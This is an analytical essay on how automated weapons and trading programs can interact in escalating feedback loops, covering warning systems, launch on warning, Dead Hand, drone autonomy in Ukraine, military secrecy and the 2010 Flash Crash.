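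Imperfect warning systems can gradually make two enemies more likely to attack each other by mistake. A warning system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A country that becomes more afraid will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its enemy then has more to fear, so it acts on weaker evidence too. Schelling showed that this process settles down only if the strengths of the two sides' responses to each other multiply to less than 1. This is the same condition as for loop gain, applied to the probability of a mistaken attack.

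If each side adds 0.6 percentage points to its own false-alarm risk for every point the other adds, the gain is 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). An initial rise of 1 point on one side then grows to about 1.6 points on that side before it settles. If each adds 0.9 points, the gain is 0.81 and the same initial rise grows to about 5.3 points, even though neither side has fired.

Fear can also make designers more cautious. When an enemy's warning system gets better at detecting surprise attacks, a mistaken attack on that enemy is more likely to fail. It may then make sense to demand stronger evidence before firing.

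Schelling also pointed out that two business partners face the same problem if each suspects the other of planning to run off with their joint assets. The spiral requires distrust and an advantage in moving first, but not hatred. Military enemies usually distrust each other, and how much they gain by moving first depends largely on the weapons they build.

### Launch on warning and predelegation

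A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground can adopt launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. If it fears losing its leaders, it can use predelegation, authorizing subordinates or machines in advance to use force. Both make retaliation more certain by leaving less time to catch a mistake or fewer people who might catch it.

According to Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, the United States has built the ability to respond during an attack, before it loses most of its nuclear forces, its command system or the president. He argues that an option to delay the response would make everyone safer. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop* that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated nuclear launch authority in various circumstances. Arceneaux, a specialist in nuclear command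 at the University of Colorado, argues that giving lower-level commanders the ability to launch early in a crisis endangers stability, because it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war when they have the least reliable information.

Faster conventional weapons can push governments the same way. Michael Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leaders may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They could then adopt launch on warning or predelegation even without automating their nuclear forces.

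The Soviet leadership already feared an American attack when Stanislav Petrov dismissed the false alarm in September 1983. A Soviet computer program called VRYAN assessed the risk of an American first strike, but its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to another scare that year, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

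The level of fear matters because how officers interpret an alarm depends on how likely they already thought an attack was. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000, an alarm has about a 9% chance of being real. If a crisis leads officers to believe the chance of an attack is 1 in 500, they would put the chance that the alarm is real at about 66%. An alarm they would have ignored a month earlier is now above both the 30% and the 60% thresholds in the earlier example. The estimate of 1 in 500 may itself come from a biased program or from the enemy's reaction to the officers' own alert.

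A launch system programmed to fire on an alarm like the one Petrov dismissed would have fired. Horowitz warns that countries that trust automated warning completely might remove officers like Petrov, or that the officers might remain but trust the machine over their own judgment. But Horowitz also argues that software that recognizes a launch sooner gives leaders more time before impact, which they could use to check the report. Faster detection helps leaders be cautious as long as nobody uses the extra minutes to fire earlier.

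### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

If a radio-controlled drone lands or flies home when it loses its operator's signal, an enemy can exploit this cautious default and stop its attack with a jammer. Leys expected capable opponents to target communications early in any war, so this problem is not limited to drones.

Designers in Ukraine have responded to jamming by having the drone finish the attack itself. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces AI drones into use in Ukraine"), Valle (2026) reported in June that people still flew each drone by hand until it was near the target. Neural networks then recognized objects and steered the drone the rest of the way, so jamming around the target gave less protection. According to the article, full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily.

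Russia has worked on navigation en route to the target as well as on the final approach. Murdoch (2026) reported in October, in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, that these drones can navigate by stored pictures of the terrain. They therefore depend less on satellite signals, which Ukraine can jam. In September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) ("Without GPS and constant communication") that AI was helping drones and missiles navigate, recognize targets and correct their routes under jamming, but could not yet fully replace an operator.

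Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that had autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia began developing the technology in 2023, and some of its designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Russia has also been sending jet-powered drones in daytime, although they are more effective at night. Analysts think it is using these flights to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

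McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes a general move toward full autonomy. But jamming has also encouraged a design that keeps a person in control. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable that carries the operator's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported in September that these drones made up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. So designers can respond to jamming without removing the operator. Cables suit short flights, however, and a drone crossing hundreds of kilometres has to rely on something else.

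The evidence from Ukraine is strong on what designers do under jamming but weak on how wars start, because the two armies are already fighting and an operator or planner has usually ordered the attack that the drone completes. A fail-deadly weapon, meaning one that attacks if it loses contact or command, is much more dangerous when it is a patrol drone in a standoff. Rival forces can jam each other's radios without hurting anyone, but a fail-deadly drone would respond to the jamming with lethal force. In a loop, this would be a very high reaction factor, and the jamming would also cut the drone off from the people who could have reduced it.

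### Automatic retaliation as a threat

The Soviet Union applied a partly fail-deadly rule to nuclear war. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a Cold War system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone activated it, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If it found none, it treated the leaders as dead and gave launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch. Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how Perimeter worked and on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

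A dead hand like the Soviet Perimeter system may be safer than launch on warning. Perimeter waited for explosions on the ground, which are much harder to misread than a flash on a satellite image. A Soviet leader who trusted it could also wait out a doubtful alarm, since killing the leadership would not prevent retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) recount in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American dead hand to deter nuclear attacks on Washington.

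Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about automatic threats in support of aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, because the leader could back down at the last moment. Handing the decision to a computer makes backing down harder, so the threat is easier to believe. The standard comparison is the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other can see that they must swerve to avoid a crash.

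Three survey experiments in Britain tested this idea. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

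| Study | Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 percentage points higher if automated | Lower if automated; 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9% |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher if automated | No statistically significant difference |
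| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | About 39% in both cases | About 9 percentage points lower if automated |

The second study removed the sentences that explicitly stated that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The third used the same milder wording but showed every member of Parliament (MP) both versions in random order.

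The MPs' answers are the hardest to interpret, because MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat but did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or thought that voters would more readily forgive them for giving in to a computer. The experiment tested neither explanation. The nine-point difference also amounts to only about ten people in a sample of 117.

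The earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop*, includes a vaguer Russian warning that did not mention the use of nuclear weapons. The MPs' average opposition to defying Russia, on a seven-point scale, was 2.5 after the vague warning, 2.8 after the explicit threat under Putin's control and 3.0 after the automated one. Most of the increase therefore came from stating the threat openly rather than from automating it.

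The public in the first study also rated the risk of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher when the system was automated, while MPs' ratings did not differ significantly. The fear of an accident could discourage a government from building such a system, but it could also encourage one, because that fear is part of what makes the threat work. The surveys measured how targets say they would respond in an imagined crisis, once it was confirmed that the machine was on. They did not test whether leaders would give up control, or whether a real enemy would believe that they had.

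An automated threat makes stability depend on the other side's response. One side commits to an enormous reaction in the hope that the other will not react at all, in which case no exchange begins. If the other side does not give in, or a sensor mistakes an exercise for an attack, the enormous reaction follows. The risk is greater if both governments make such threats, because then neither can back down.

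### When militaries refuse to give up control

Horowitz takes the danger of automated threats seriously, but he also gives the best-developed reply to the fear that militaries will rush into automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* he argues that militaries want weapons that work, which rules out those with serious safety flaws. They also want to control their weapons, especially the most destructive ones, and leaders usually avoid limiting their own options in a crisis. In 2016, for example, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers said he wanted people aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions. The United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

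Horowitz acknowledges that Russia is an exception. Putin announced in 2018 that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, although its progress is disputed. Horowitz also says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question. His argument is therefore a prediction based on what militaries generally want, and the examples come mostly from the United States, which is confident that its nuclear forces would survive an attack.

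*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that countries are more likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. Horowitz later named North Korea and possibly Pakistan as countries that might be tempted to accept it. He adds that autocrats may like machines because they distrust their own soldiers, and that the risk is greatest while a technology is new and people overestimate it.

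One formula combines the pressures towards caution and speed. Let *F* be the loss from firing when no attack is coming, and *M* the extra loss from waiting when one is. Firing is better once the probability of an attack exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). In the first example above, *F* was 60 and *M* was 100 − 60 = 40, so the threshold was 60%.

Suppose a ship that fires at a false alarm wastes an interceptor worth 1, while waiting during a real attack loses a ship worth 99. Firing is then the better choice once the chance of a real attack exceeds 1%, so automatic fire is easy to justify. If a mistaken shot could destroy an airliner, and the designers count that as heavily as losing the ship, the threshold rises to 50%. A mistaken nuclear launch might be a loss of 1,000. For a country whose submarines can retaliate later, waiting might add only 50 to its losses, so it should hold fire until it is about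 95% sure the attack is real. If the country would lose its whole arsenal, waiting might add 1,000, and the threshold falls to 50%.

Designers can therefore be expected to favour caution where forces can survive the first blow and mistakes would be very harmful, and speed where a weapon or the people it protects may not survive a delay and a mistaken shot seems likely to do little harm. Drones and close-in defences often meet the conditions for speed, which is why they have become more automatic while nuclear commanders have mostly kept people in charge. The most worrying case is a vulnerable nuclear force, because firing in error and waiting too long would both be disastrous.

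An enemy affects *M* directly, since every improvement in its ability to strike first makes waiting more dangerous. Designers may also underestimate *F*. They can count the wasted interceptor and the airliner shot down by mistake, but the greatest harm from a mistaken shot may come from the enemy's reply, which depends on rules the designers have never seen.

### The speed race among trading firms

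Trading firms also race one another. Suppose a liquidity provider offers 1,000 shares at $20.00 and news raises their value to $20.05. If a faster firm buys them before the provider cancels the offer, the provider loses $50. The provider can pay for a quicker connection, but it has to be faster than its rivals, who can pay for one too. As with weapons, each firm's speed gives the others a reason to become faster, even if all of them would save money by staying slow.

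A trading firm can usually stop safely when it is slow, confused or cut off. If its program loses its data, the program can cancel its orders and stop. The firm gives up some profit and may be left holding shares it would rather sell, but nobody attacks it for stopping. Knight Capital would have lost far less if its router had stopped in the first minute. A ship that stops defending itself while a missile approaches may be sunk. A trading firm therefore usually loses little by stopping when in doubt, while a military unit that does so can be destroyed. This is a serious problem for the claim that designers who face an enemy will be more cautious.

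However, higher stakes alone do not make people act sooner, because the threshold depends on the ratio of the loss from acting unnecessarily to the loss from acting too late. An investor who fears a crash might lose 0.1% by selling and buying back unnecessarily, and 5% by selling too late. It makes sense to sell once the chance of a crash passes 2%, far below any of the nuclear thresholds above. Fear of being last can therefore set off a wave of selling on evidence far too weak to persuade a government to launch a missile, though an investor who sells by mistake can buy the shares back the next morning.

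## What secrecy does to the interaction

The harm from a mistaken shot depends largely on how the enemy's systems respond, and armed forces work hard to hide how their own systems would respond.

A force can hide an automated weapon's code, its capabilities (such as its range and what its sensors can detect), and the conditions under which it fires. It can also reveal one of these without the others. For instance, a navy could announce that its ships will fire at any drone that comes within 20 kilometres without disclosing how far its missiles reach or how its software tells a drone from a seabird. Firing conditions matter most for stability, because they set the threshold for reacting and largely determine the reaction factor. Hidden capabilities matter more to political leaders, who must judge whether they would win a war.

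Trading firms hide much the same things as militaries do, including their code and the prices at which their programs will start to sell. Scharre says this secrecy makes competing programs more likely to interact in unexpected ways. So if militaries understand opposing weapons less well than trading firms understand each other's programs, secret code cannot be the whole explanation.

### What markets reveal anyway

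Exchanges publish prices and trades almost immediately. Everyone who trades on an exchange follows the same rules, including those for which orders the exchange fills first and when it halts trading. A firm that cannot read a rival's program can still see prices move when the program trades, and has millions of chances a day to watch.

Suppose two systems react badly to each other once in every 10,000 encounters. Trading programs that meet a million times a day would show the fault about 100 times on the first day. Two border patrols that meet three times a week would take 64 years, on average, to show it once. A record without incidents is also much weaker evidence of safety for the patrols. After a year without one, or about 150 encounters, we could be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 2%. After a million uneventful encounters, the limit would be three in a million.

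Markets regularly produce small failures that firms and regulators can investigate. According to Scharre, rapid price drops trip a handful of circuit breakers on an average trading day, and they tripped more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015.

But frequent encounters test only the behaviour that programs use. Knight Capital's router traded for seven years after the firm broke Power Peg's counting step, and nobody noticed because Power Peg was switched off. Millions of encounters in calm conditions also reveal little about how programs will behave in a panic.

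### Wartime reserve modes

Knight left an untested behaviour in its system by accident, but armed forces do something similar on purpose. They keep some settings and procedures for their radars, radios, weapons and other equipment unused until war. These are called wartime reserve modes. For example, a radar might have frequencies that it never uses in peacetime, so that no enemy has a jammer ready for them. *JP 3-85*, the US military's 2020 doctrine on operations in the electromagnetic spectrum, says these modes help if opposing commanders do not know about or understand them beforehand, but an enemy who knew of them could exploit or neutralize them. An earlier manual, *JP 3-13.1*, noted that forces "seldom, if ever" use these modes before a war or emergency.

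Opponents try to discover secret settings in advance. *JP 3-85* describes electromagnetic probing, or sending signals into an opponent's equipment to learn what it does. A crew that suspects a probe has good reason to respond with its ordinary settings, so a rival's peacetime recordings mostly capture what the crew was willing to show.

Suppose that in peacetime side A has a reaction factor of 0.8 and side B has one of 0.9. The loop gain is 0.72, and over years of encounters both sides see disturbances die out. In a crisis both sides switch to their reserve modes, and the factors rise to 1.3 and 1.1. The loop gain is now 1.43, so a disturbance doubles in about two rounds. Each side could have tested its own reserve modes against the other's known peacetime behaviour. But neither had access to both sets of reserve modes and so could not test them against each other, which means the two sets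 would interact for the first time in the crisis.

The reserve modes might not raise the reaction factors, because many of them change how a radar transmits rather than when a battery fires. They would then affect stability less directly. An automated system might classify an unfamiliar signal as hostile, or a commander might see the change of settings as preparation for an attack. No publicly known incident seems to have begun this way.

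Newer equipment may make the problem worse. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) describes systems that analyse signals, learn from them and adapt on their own. When such a system receives a signal that an enemy has never used, even its owner may not know how it will respond.

### How secrecy can help stability

Secrecy makes a system harder to exploit. In *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Eckersley (2018) explained that markings can make image-recognition software mistake a harmless object for a threat, or the reverse. Such attacks are very easy for someone who can inspect the software's internals. They are also possible without inspection, and an attacker who can test the software repeatedly may be able to work out how it operates.

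The rarity of military encounters helps here because it gives an enemy fewer chances to test a weapon, though it also hides faults from the weapon's owner. Exploiters can observe how trading programs behave every day. An enemy looks for the input that provokes the largest reaction, and secrecy makes that input harder to find.

Uncertainty can also deter. Suppose a coastal battery fires at any drone that comes within 20 kilometres. The drone's commander values each kilometre closer at 1 and counts being fired on as a loss of 50. A commander who knows the rule will send the drone to just outside 20 kilometres. If the rule is secret and the commander thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 30 kilometres, the drone will stay at 30, 10 kilometres farther away, because each further kilometre inward adds 2.5 to the expected loss and only 1 to the gain.

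Secrecy deters the commander only if the commander realizes how uncertain the limit is. Suppose past flights or a bad intelligence report have wrongly persuaded the commander that the limit lies between 5 and 15 kilometres. The drone will then fly to 15 kilometres, and the battery will fire. Publishing the rule would have prevented this.

### Private information and planning for the worst

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that only two mechanisms can explain why rational leaders who know that war is costly fail to find a settlement both sides would prefer. Either they have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain.

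The first mechanism applies directly to hidden military capabilities. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Based on the forces both can see, A has a 60% chance of winning. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both would prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 to war.

Now suppose each side has a secret jamming mode that it believes adds 15 percentage points to its chance of winning. A thinks its chance is 75% and will not accept less than 65. B thinks A's chance is 45% and will not offer more than 55. No settlement satisfies both sides, although the two modes would cancel out if both were known.

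Telling each other about their secret modes would not solve the problem. Once A revealed its mode, B could start work on a countermeasure. B would also have reason to doubt A's claim, since a government without a secret mode could gain by pretending to have one.

Sensible governments would assume that their rivals have secrets too. If each allowed for six points of hidden strength on the other side, A would accept 59 and B would offer 61, so a settlement would be possible again. Private information can prevent a settlement when governments underestimate their rivals' hidden strength, or when they knowingly gamble that the other side will back down.

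Fearon was explaining wars that leaders choose. A flash war would begin without that choice, so his argument applies mainly to what leaders decide after the first automated exchange. It may also matter more as weapons come to depend on software. In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warn that this shift could make rivals' strength harder to judge, because a country can count a rival's ships but can't see how good the software aboard them is. They add that AI could have the opposite effect by improving intelligence collection.

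Secrecy also encourages governments to plan for the worst, and the effect depends on which worst case they have in mind. If B worries that A might react strongly, it has reason to react mildly itself, because the stronger A's reaction is, the milder B's must be to keep the loop stable.

If B instead worries that A is about to attack, secrecy pushes B towards firing sooner. A government that suspects its rival of hiding a way to blind its radars expects to lose more if struck first, so it may attack on weaker evidence. This second fear probably has more influence on how armed forces prepare, because they exist to defeat attacks and, as Directive 3000.09 illustrates, give little attention to escalation in their reviews.

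The same fear can lead countries to test less. CNAS describes a possible "race to the bottom" on safety, in which countries field poorly tested systems because they think others will deploy first. Each country's haste would then confirm the others' fear. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that similar pressure may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War.

### What two programs could gain by reading each other

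If secrecy causes these problems, complete openness might solve them. A precise example from game theory is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses the example of two programmers who must decide whether to let the public use some of their disk space. The numbers below are invented but follow the paper's ranking of payoffs. Each pair lists A's payoff first, then B's.

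| | B shares | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by refusing and 2 by sharing. If B refuses, A gets 1 by refusing and 0 by sharing. The same is true for B, so each side always does better by refusing, and both end up with 1. If they played repeatedly, each could punish the other's refusal later, but here they play only once.

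Tennenholtz has the players submit programs instead of choosing directly. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other's text. One possible program shares if the two texts are identical and refuses otherwise. If both players submit it, the texts match and each gets 2. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program refuses, so A gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. It sustains cooperation without repeated play or an outside enforcer.

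He also proved that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that the players can produce and that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. If one player submits a different program, the rest punish that player as severely as the game allows. Some of these outcomes are very unequal, and mutual refusal remains an equilibrium too, so openness makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it.

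Cooperation that depends on matching texts is fragile, because a single extra space would make two otherwise identical programs refuse to cooperate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, used mathematical logic to design programs that reason about what the other program will do. These can cooperate even when their texts differ, and they never cooperate with a program that defects. Such programs would suit rival armed forces better, since their software would never be identical.

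However, Tennenholtz's players know that the program they read is the one that will run, because a shared computer reads and runs both programs. Rival armed forces have no such computer, so one side could replace the software in a missile battery the day after an inspector approved it. Wartime reserve modes make this worse, because a force could honestly show its peacetime settings and still plan to use others in war.

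Openness would also help an enemy attack the weapon. In the disk-space game, a player who reads the other's program can only share or refuse, but a military that reads a weapon's program could look for markings that fool the target-recognition software, or for a flaw that lets a hacker take control. The owner could not take the information back if relations later worsened.

Software errors create a further danger. Tennenholtz assumes that submitting a faulty program carries a heavy penalty, so sensible players avoid it. This keeps the mathematics simple, but real weapons have software errors anyway. If two armed forces programmed their systems to attack whenever the programs' texts did not match, the punishment that sustains cooperation in the game would act as a very large reaction factor, and one corrupted file could start a war.

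### Disclosing behaviour and keeping the code secret

Horowitz and Scharre observe in their CNAS report that outsiders can see what an autonomous vehicle does even though they cannot see how it is programmed. Countries could therefore agree on rules for how such vehicles behave around each other, as navies already do for encounters at sea. Each side could then check the other's compliance by watching the vehicles, without reading their code. Horowitz and Scharre offer this and their other measures as ideas for study, not as firm recommendations.

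A country could also declare a rule by itself, for example by announcing that its autonomous ships will fire back if anyone fires on them. If every country adopted this rule and also programmed its vehicles never to shoot first, the result could be stable. The rule raises the threshold for lethal force, so a close approach or a radar signal does not provoke a shot. The American pilot who fired on a Patriot battery in 2003 after a radar warning would have had to hold fire. But the rule does not make the response any weaker once someone has fired, or once a sensor wrongly reports that someone has.

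A rule of restraint also has to be safe to follow. The rules for attacking merchant ships before the First World War assumed that a warship could deal with a merchant ship on the surface. A submarine that surfaced to comply put itself at risk, and submarines were soon attacking without following the rules. A promise to shoot second would also be dangerous to keep if the first shot were likely to destroy the vehicle that waited.

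Another of their ideas is to mark vehicles with lights, paint or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. This would be hard because many systems can change modes and their own operators have sometimes misunderstood them, as the Patriot crew did when it switched its launchers to "ready" in 2003. An enemy reading a signal from a distance would know even less, and a signal that the enemy trusted but misunderstood could be worse than no signal. The owner might also have reason to lie. According to an analysis in Lawfare, which makes the point about AI generally, lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of what its owner intends.

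Governments could also publish how they test autonomous weapons without publishing the results or the technical details. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other countries to conduct them without releasing its own. The drawback is that an enemy might learn to build more reliable weapons. Those weapons would be more effective in a war but less likely to start one by mistake, so whether this is bad depends on which danger is greater. Eckersley favors openness in peacetime, arguing that it would be against American interests for Russia to deploy autonomous weapons that react in unexpected ways, and vice versa. He wants research on reliability to be public and rival armed forces to vet their systems for feedback loops before deploying them.

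Horowitz returned to such steps, generally called confidence-building measures, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He argues that psychology and organizational habits will affect nuclear risk more than the technology will, which is partly why he thinks these measures could help.

Of the three things a force can hide, firing conditions are probably the best to disclose. Publishing them would warn an opponent what to avoid without revealing how the weapon recognizes its targets or how well it performs. Publishing the exact limit would encourage the opponent to operate just outside it, but a government can publish a wider limit than the real one. The coastal battery's owner could tell others to stay 30 kilometres away while programming the battery to fire only within 20. The battery would then not fire on a drone that strayed to 25 kilometres, although an opponent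 who noticed this might start to ignore the warning.

Reserve modes are the hardest part of the problem, because observers cannot tell in peacetime how a force will behave after it switches to them. Two governments could keep the option of using secret frequencies and jamming techniques in a crisis, but promise that switching to them would not change the conditions under which their weapons fire. Neither could fully verify the other's promise in advance. But each could test its weapons to make sure it was keeping its own promise, and would have good reason to do so if it feared an accidental war.

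## Who keeps markets stable, and why

Two rival governments can promise restraint, but neither can force the other to keep its promise. In a stock or futures market, the exchange can stop trading, and a regulator can fine or ban a firm. Most traders also want the market to open again the next day. The shared-interest claim is that this common wish keeps markets stable. If it is right, traders should support a falling market even when nobody can force them to.

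### What each party earns, and what a crash costs it

| Party | What it earns | What a crash costs it | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Fees on trades, and sales of price data | Customers' trust | Keep trading orderly and apply halts |
| Voluntary liquidity provider | The gap between its buying and selling prices | Losses on whatever it bought on the way down | Obey order limits, but it can leave at any time |
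| Market maker with formal duties | The same gap, plus payments or privileges | The same losses | Offer prices for a set part of the day |
| Clearing house | Fees for guaranteeing trades | The debts of members who cannot pay | Collect deposits and cover defaults |
| Regulator | Nothing from trading | Public confidence and its own reputation | Write rules and enforce them |

An exchange has less incentive to keep markets calm than it appears to. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. On the day of the 2010 crash, traders bought and sold more than twice as many contracts as on an average day earlier that week. An exchange that charges a fee on every contract earns more on such a day, and loses money only later, if frightened investors stay away.

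A clearing house has more to lose, because it stands between the buyer and the seller of each contract and pays if either defaults. To protect itself, it collects deposits from its members, called margin, and demands more when prices move against them. Members also pay into a common fund. When the Norwegian power trader Einar Aas defaulted at Nasdaq's clearing house in September 2018, that fund lost about €107 million, most of it other members' money. Members therefore have a common stake, since each can lose money through another's recklessness. But demands for more margin can deepen a crash, because members who cannot meet them have to sell.

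*Don't blame HFT* explains that a liquidity provider's spread, the gap between its buying and selling prices, must at least cover what the provider loses to better-informed traders. As a rule of thumb, the paper says, a fair spread equals the price's volatility divided by the square root of the frequency of trades. If volatility rises tenfold in a panic and trades become only four times as frequent, the fair spread becomes five times as wide. A provider that kept its usual spread would lose money on average, so a prudent one widens the spread or leaves the market.

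A common stake does not change this calculation much. Suppose 20 liquidity providers would each lose $3 million in a crash. Staying in the market has an expected cost of $1 million per firm, and each firm that stays reduces the damage by 5%. Staying therefore saves the firm $150,000 and the whole group $3 million. Each firm does better by leaving, even though all 20 would be better off if everyone stayed. A fine for leaving or a payment for staying would change the decision if it exceeded $850,000.

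### The crash of 6 May 2010

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, published a joint report on the crash later in 2010. Prices were already volatile that day when, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

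The program's selling added to the volume that set its pace, which created a feedback loop. If each contract it sold led to *m* contracts of trading in the next minute, the next round of selling would be 0.09*m* times as large. The selling would keep growing by itself only if *m* exceeded about 11. That is a lot of resale for one contract, which is a reason to doubt that this loop alone caused the crash, but the loop could still have added substantially to the selling. If *m* were 5.5, each round would be about half as large as the one before, and the program's total selling in response to a disturbance would be about twice the first round.

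The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. If it kept to its target, about 390,000 contracts changed hands in that time, roughly five times the usual pace.

The E-mini market is a good test of the shared-interest claim because it imposed no market-making duties on anyone. Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every trade to sort more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. The 16 high-frequency traders and about 190 slower market makers bought and sold all day while holding small positions. "Fundamental" buyers and sellers built up large positions. "Opportunistic" traders moved in and out in bigger swings, and some of them bought futures while selling the matching shares.

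As the price fell, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than fundamental buyers bought. High-frequency traders bought at first, but their combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts. Shortly before trading paused, they quickly sold about 2,000 of these, and the price dropped further. Slower market makers never held more than 1,500 contracts and kept what they had bought until after the pause. Opportunistic traders absorbed most of the imbalance and passed the pressure on to the stock market by selling shares at the same time.

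At 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the level that morning. A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini, then stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still place, change and cancel orders. The exchange reopened with an auction, as it does each morning, and the price stabilized. By 3:08 p.m. it was nearly back to its level before the fall.

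Some critics say many high-frequency firms in the stock market switched off their programs when liquidity was most needed. In the E-mini, high-frequency firms mostly kept trading. Their share of the volume fell from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so they traded at least 60% more contracts than usual. Kirilenko and colleagues found no significant change in the overall relationship between these traders' holdings and the price while it was falling. That relationship did change for the slower market makers, some of whom did not trade at all that day.

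So the fast traders kept trading as they did every day, holding small positions briefly and passing them on. A model by Huang and Wang, which Kirilenko and colleagues discuss, helps explain why this was not enough to rescue the market. Being constantly ready to buy is expensive, so market makers choose to carry less risk than a sudden wave of selling requires. The two classes together never held more than 6,000 contracts, against an imbalance of 34,000. A rule forcing them all to stay would not have closed that gap unless it had also forced them to hold far more.

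The pause is the most likely reason the fall ended when it did, because the recovery began almost as soon as trading resumed. But this is a single event, and buyers might have arrived anyway. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, responded that its safeguards had worked as designed and that its markets had functioned properly all day. Its market did recover first. But between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 stocks and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchange's safeguard could not stop those trades because they took place outside its market.

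### Traders with duties and traders without them

According to InvestmentNews' *Are high-tech market makers making a mess of the markets?*, exchanges relaxed market makers' duties over the decade before the crash, while market making became less profitable and automated firms took on more of it. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, asked whether firms that act as market makers in normal times should have to support the market in bad ones. *Minimum obligations of market makers*, a paper for the British government, sets out what such a duty could require: a maximum spread, a minimum quantity, or a minimum share of the day during which a firm must offer prices.

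The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) assigns one designated market maker to every stock. When a stock's average volume falls below 1 million shares a day, its market maker must match the best price in the country at least 15% of the time in the following month, instead of 10%. The exchange also pays the market maker 0.35 cents a share instead of 0.30 when it supplies liquidity. *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality* (Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng, 2018) separates the effect of these contract terms from the effect of volume by comparing months just above the threshold with months just below it.

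Spreads were narrower under the stronger contract. Most of the improvement came on other exchanges, where the duty did not apply, and the NYSE lost market share to them. Bessembinder and colleagues think that rivals offer better prices when they know they can pass unwanted shares to the designated market maker, so a duty on one firm encourages others to provide liquidity voluntarily. They found no such effects at made-up thresholds of 0.5 million and 1.5 million shares, which makes coincidence unlikely. But the duty and the payment change at the same threshold, so the study cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the money.

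In Chile, van Kervel (2025) found something similar after a reform gave tax benefits to companies that hired market makers. About half of the reduction in spreads came from the market makers' obligations, and the rest came from other traders who voluntarily improved their prices.

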